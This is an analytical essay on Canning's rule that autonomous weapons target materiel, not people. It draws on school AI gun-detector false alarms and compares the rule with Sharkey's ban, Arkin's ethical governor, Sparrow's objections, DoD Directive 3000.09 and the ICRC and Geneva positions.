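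Canning called such tricks spoofing, and his answer to them was the data recorder. A recording might show that the enemy had disguised a civilian truck as a missile launcher. It would be less useful in the school example, because it would prove the enemy's guilt only if the sensors had recorded him putting the weapon there. A recording might also incriminate an attacker who had ignored the likely harm to civilians.

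The larger difficulty is that the recorder helps only after an attack, so it won't stop an enemy who wants pictures of dead civilians from getting them. Engineers could use the recordings to make the next version harder to fool, and commanders could use them to defend themselves in public.

### Gun detectors in schools

Many American schools now use software that looks for guns, and its mistakes tend to become public more often than military ones. One widely used system comes from Omnilert, a company in Virginia. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that it searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that resemble firearms. Like Canning's machine, it looks for objects and does not try to identify people. When an alert passes a set threshold, the company's staff review it before sending it to the school.

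On 20 October 2025, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, the AI weapons detection system flagged a teenager who had been eating a bag of Doritos. According to a lawsuit four students filed in November 2026, police arrived with guns drawn, made them kneel, and handcuffed and searched them. Griffith (2026) reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* that the complaint accuses school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts".

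Someone had caught the mistake and canceled the alert before the police came. According to an inspector general's report quoted in the Baltimore Banner, the principal watched the video and tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. Having a person check a machine's alert is of little use if the result doesn't reach the armed officers responding to it.

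Other schools have had similar trouble. A few weeks later, police searched Parkville High School in the same county after another Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. In Pennsylvania, Hempfield Area High School switched off a different system, Wi-AI, because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, as TechSpot reported in *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). That system was presumably unfinished, since the school had agreed to help train it.

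These systems also find real guns. In *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, Carder (2026) reports that one district's detector identified six. This refutes the claim that machines can never tell weapons from other things, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how many guns the detectors missed and how many harmless objects they flagged.

Matthews reports that Baltimore County connected the software to more than 7,000 cameras. Even if each camera raised only one false alert every ten years, the county would get about 700 a year, or roughly two a day.

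A school is in some ways an unfair test for a military robot. Guns are very rare there, and a school may prefer a sensitive detector because missing a gun could be disastrous. An armed robot could use a higher threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more weapons. It could also move closer or check with radar. But the school was an easier test in one respect, because nobody at Kenwood was trying to fool the camera.

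### Vehicles, aircraft and drones

Large weapons should be easier to recognize than rifles. A tank is big and hot, and its shape resembles very few things that civilians own. Ordinary trucks are harder, because armies and insurgents use them for the same reasons that farmers do. A machine may need information about who is using a truck or a rifle, and why.

Aircraft and missiles stand out against the sky, but a machine can still mistake one for the other. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men aboard, after the system classified it as an incoming missile. Canning listed Patriot among the precedents on his slides. The Tornado was a weapon, but it belonged to an ally, so a machine that recognizes weapons must also be able to tell whose they are.

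The war in Ukraine has brought a more limited kind of autonomy into regular use. Some drones can lock on to a vehicle and steer themselves for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the link to the operator. Usually a person has already chosen the vehicle, so a hit shows only that the software can follow a target, which is easier than finding one and deciding whether it is lawful.

Enemy drones are probably the best targets for Canning's rule, since they have nobody aboard and civilians rarely fly drones over a front line. The machine still has to tell them apart from friendly drones and birds.

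Both sides in Ukraine also set up inflatable or wooden copies of tanks and missile launchers. A drone that destroys a decoy wastes its warhead but may not hurt anybody, while one that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier could kill everyone on board. A legal weapons review would therefore need separate error rates for decoys and civilian vehicles, which a drone's overall hit rate doesn't provide.

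## How does the rule compare with rival proposals and with government policy?

In 2014 Canning compared his rule with two rival proposals. Noel Sharkey called for a ban. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted armed robots to carry software that checks each attack against the law and may approve killing a person. Canning ranked the three in a chart that shows no data or method, so the ranking is only his opinion.

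The proposals differ in what they would let a machine attack without an operator:

| Target | Sharkey | Arkin | Canning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incoming missile | Tolerated | Yes, if the software approves | Yes |
| A crewed tank | No | Yes, if the software approves | Yes |
| A rifle in a soldier's hands | No | Yes, if the software approves | Yes |
| The soldier | No | Yes, if the software approves | No |

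### Sharkey's ban

Sharkey was mainly concerned about weapons that choose their own targets, not every armed robot. In 2009 he helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigned against such weapons. In later work he distinguished them from defenses that "sense and react to military objects", such as Phalanx. He and Canning therefore roughly agree about defenses against incoming missiles.

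His doubts about whether machines can recognize targets are only part of the case for a ban, and better software could resolve them. Robert Sparrow, another founder of the committee, offers arguments that would hold even if the software improved. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) points out that robots may make war more likely because they let a government use force without its own soldiers being killed. He also thinks military competition pushes states toward autonomy so strongly that a treaty may be the only way to stop it.

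Canning's rule does nothing about the risk that robots will make wars easier to start, and it could make that risk worse, because a government might be more willing to go to war if it expected its machines to destroy the enemy's weapons with few deaths on either side. The rule would also be hard to enforce by treaty, because a robot that aims at rifles and one that aims at riflemen could look identical to an inspector. Sharkey's ban has a similar weakness, since a remotely controlled drone may need only new software to become autonomous.

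The main argument against a ban is that a military would lose weapons that can fight without contact with an operator. Remote control needs a data link, which an enemy can jam, and Sparrow expects communication satellites to be among the first targets in a major war. Submarines have to keep radio silence near the enemy, so an operator can't steer an uncrewed one through a battle. A military would give up less under Canning's rule than under a ban, because a machine that lost contact with its operator could still attack materiel, but not people.

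### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin called his software an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It works roughly like this:

1. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions taken from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break any of them, the robot cannot fire.
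3. The governor checks whether the robot's orders positively require the attack. If they merely allow it, the robot still holds its fire.
4. The governor looks for a weapon and an aim that would do the job without excessive harm to civilians. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

Arkin's best argument, which Lin and colleagues also made, is a comparison with human soldiers. Robots would feel no fear or anger, and he expected them to have better sensors and combine information faster. If they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, refusing to use them would mean more civilian deaths.

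The governor's last step is a proportionality test. Canning's design has no such test, and a machine would need one in a case like the mortar in the hospital car park.

Sparrow replied that a lower death toll would not settle the matter. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow thinks we owe civilians perfect compliance, even though soldiers seldom achieve it, so comparing averages works only for someone who cares only about the total number of deaths. This seems too strict a rule for choosing between weapons, because a commander who must use one has good reason to prefer the one that kills fewer civilians.

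Sparrow also objected that ethics is not a set of clear rules, and that computers would be unable to apply ideas such as intention and legitimacy for the foreseeable future. That forecast now looks wrong, since language models routinely reason about such ideas. But the governor still depends on data from the robot's sensors. If they misidentify a farmer as a fighter, the governor will apply the right rules to false information.

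Canning and Dabringer made two objections of their own in 2010. The first was that the governor would contain undetected software faults. They thought there was almost no chance of delivering something so complex without bugs, even after extensive testing, and asked how anyone would know that the last bug was gone.

No one could prove that the software in Canning's machine was free of faults either. It has to recognize a weapon, warn the person holding it, detect whether he has let go, and return control to an operator when the target is a person. Canning can fairly say that his program has less to do, particularly when it only has to intercept missiles, and that a fault is more likely to direct the weapon at an object than at a person. But firing at an object could still harm whoever is holding it, including a child.

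The objection is also too broad, because it would rule out Aegis and Patriot, which Canning cited as precedents. It is more useful to ask how often a system fails and how much harm each failure does.

Their second objection came from lawyers, who warned that a machine designed to target people was unlikely to pass a legal weapons review. This now looks less certain, because Pentagon policy has since set out a way for officials to approve such a machine.

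The two designs are compatible. An engineer could add "never aim at a person" to the governor's list of prohibitions, and the system would then follow Canning's rule while also checking the risk to bystanders.

Canning and Dabringer also described a proposal by the philosopher Peter Asaro, which matters for the part of Canning's rule that leaves attacks on people to human operators. Asaro wanted designers to study how operators of remote weapons make moral decisions, and then build controls that help them make better ones. He suggested that operators may need to feel some of the stress of combat to feel empathy for the people on their screens. If he is right, leaving a decision to a person is not enough, because a bored operator responsible for 20 machines may not decide well.

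### Respect for the people inside the target

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that something would be wrong with attacks by autonomous weapons even if the machines reliably told military from civilian targets. He makes a large concession to Canning by accepting that machines may be able to do this very reliably in limited settings, such as attacks on ships, tanks, self-propelled artillery and aircraft, and might even do it better than people.

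He starts from a 1972 article by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, we must aim at him as a person, and he must be able to recognize himself as its object. On this view a soldier can shoot an enemy without denying his humanity. Sparrow then considers two ways of describing an attack by a robot:

- If the robot does the killing, no human being has decided that this particular person should die, so nobody stands in the relation to him that respect requires.
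- If the robot is only a tool, the relation holds between the victim and the commander who sent it, much as it does when an officer launches a cruise missile at people he will never identify. The wrong must then lie in what the choice of weapon expresses. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin".

He finds the description of the robot as a tool more plausible in many cases, but it leaves him with a weaker argument, because what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. As evidence of the convention, he cites an opinion survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He admits that this hostility could fade as the weapons become familiar, as it did with artillery and submarines.

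The argument doesn't apply to a machine that shoots down a missile, since there is nobody in the missile to disrespect. Sparrow doesn't count Phalanx as autonomous, because its behavior is simple enough to predict. The argument is also fairly weak against the machine with the saw, since disarming a soldier and letting him live is arguably more respectful than shooting him.

The rule is harder to defend when the target has a crew. Canning could reply that Nagel's principle covers only what we do to people intentionally, and that his machine aims at the tank, not the crew. But this reply is less convincing when a missile is fired at a rifle. The man holding the rifle dies because of a decision that took no account of him, whereas a machine built to target soldiers would at least have had to establish that he was one. If respect means taking account of the person you kill, Canning's rule can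 make the disrespect worse. The rule avoids Sparrow's objection only where the machine attacks empty equipment or takes serious measures to keep people alive.

### Directive 3000.09 in 2012

The main US policy on these weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Canning sat on the working group for the directive and later said that it closely mirrored Dahlgren's approach.

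The directive did not ban autonomous weapons, which it defined by the absence of "further intervention by a human operator", in the words quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. It required three senior officials to approve each one before formal development and again before the military fielded it, and then exempted some kinds from this senior review. Two of the exemptions bear on Canning's claim:

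- Autonomous weapons under human supervision could defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by engaging targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets".
- Autonomous weapons could use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, against materiel.

Both exemptions separate people from things, as Canning did, so his claim has some basis. He summarized the directive as allowing full autonomy against materiel for non-lethal, non-kinetic force. This accurately describes the second exemption, but that exemption is far narrower than his rule, which would let machines destroy weapons with guns and missiles.

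The table compares his rule with the directive as issued in 2012 and as revised in 2023.

| What the machine does on its own | Canning's rule | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots down a missile aimed at a crewed ship, under supervision | Allowed | No senior review | No senior review |
| Shoots down a missile aimed at an uncrewed vessel, under supervision | Allowed | Senior review | No senior review |
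| Jams a radar | Allowed | No senior review | No senior review |
| Searches for tanks and destroys them | Allowed | Senior review | Senior review |
| Searches for soldiers and attacks them | Forbidden | Senior review | Senior review |

The directive is stricter than Canning's rule about attacks on materiel and more permissive about attacks on people. It requires the same senior review for a machine that targets tanks, the kind of weapon Canning wanted to make routine, as for one that targets soldiers. Officials may approve the machine that targets soldiers, which his rule would never allow. Some early readers thought the directive prohibited lethal autonomous attacks on people. Sparrow notes this reading but refers his readers to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who disagreed with it, and the directive's text supports Gubrud.

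Even the least harmful machine Canning describes, one that saws a rifle in half, would need senior approval. Sawing the rifle is non-lethal if all goes well, but it is presumably kinetic force, so the exemption for jamming doesn't cover it. Active Denial, a painful heat beam, is non-lethal and non-kinetic, but it isn't exempt either because it is used on people rather than materiel. The machine could use the beam without senior review only if an operator chose the target.

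It is hard to say how much of the directive's wording came from Canning. He was in the working group, and the directive does resemble his proposal. But the military already had automatic defenses against missiles, and anyone writing a policy that kept them might have exempted defensive fire against objects. Canning himself made the claim that the directive mirrored Dahlgren's approach.

### The 2023 revision and the update ordered in 2026

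The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version, moved slightly closer to Canning's proposal. The 2012 version let defensive systems engage targets other than humans, while the new one lets them "select and engage materiel targets". It also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels from senior review, but only when they target materiel. A robot under fire may therefore shoot down an incoming rocket without that review, but a robot designed to shoot back at the person who fired it needs approval. Canning was less careful about this distinction in his slide on self-defense, which advised "kill the source".

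Under the directive, semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review whatever they attack, so the line between them and autonomous weapons matters. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole type, such as every tank of a certain model. So a missile that an operator sends against one column of tanks can choose among them without senior review, but Canning's machine would need review because it looks for weapons in general. The old anti-ship Tomahawk might well count as semi-autonomous, because sailors fired it toward a vessel they already had in mind. CAPTOR would probably fall outside the directive, which doesn't apply to mines.

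The revision requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require an operator in the loop, since a commander could exercise judgment by deciding where to release a weapon. The revision also requires realistic testing and legal reviews, and its definition of failure sensibly accounts for software bugs. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible level, which would mean never firing. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The AGORA database of AI laws and policies has an entry, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, with legislative text on notifying others of such waivers.

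Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision imposed no major new limits and mostly made the process easier to follow, adding a flowchart and a working group to advise on it. The department has said little about how it has applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't easily check how the process works in practice.

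On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to this policy within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks of any change that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over force. The Pentagon said in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines autonomous weapons by the absence of further operator input and explains how to get them approved.

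The update was still pending in July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. The department is also preparing to use many more of these machines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan to have a new command for drones and robots operating by October 2027. Congress may also set its own limits. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

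### The Red Cross and the talks in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, holds a position closer to Canning's than the Pentagon's is. In May 2021 it recommended that states adopt binding rules with three parts:

- A ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- A ban on autonomous weapons that designers or users intend for applying force against people.
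- Limits on all other autonomous weapons. States might restrict them to objects that are "military objectives by nature", to short periods and small areas, and to places without civilians, and require a human supervisor who can intervene.

The ICRC and Canning both distinguish mainly between people and objects, and both leave attacks on people to weapons under human control, partly because they doubt that machines can reliably judge who is a lawful target. But the ICRC's ban covers applying force to people, while Canning's rule restricts only what the machine aims at. If a machine fires a missile at a rifle in a soldier's hands, it complies with Canning's rule, yet it is hard to deny that its users have applied force to the soldier. The ICRC's wording thus seems to close the largest gap in Canning's proposal.

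The wording is less clear about the crew of a tank. A tank is a military objective by nature, which suggests that the ICRC would allow the attack within its other limits. Those limits would still rule out much of what Canning hoped for, because a person who must be able to stop each attack in time can't supervise many machines, and a truck that both farmers and soldiers use is not military by nature.

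In October 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross", and urged states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Drafts that its expert group discussed in 2024 and 2025 listed the type of target among the things users should limit, along with the duration, area and scale of an operation. The drafts did not include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, so they distinguished less sharply between people and objects than the ICRC or Canning does.

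States met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to consider what could become the basis of a future agreement, as Travers (2026) explained beforehand in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*. Halfway through the meeting, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention's 128 parties still failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*) and settled for more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and reports that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.
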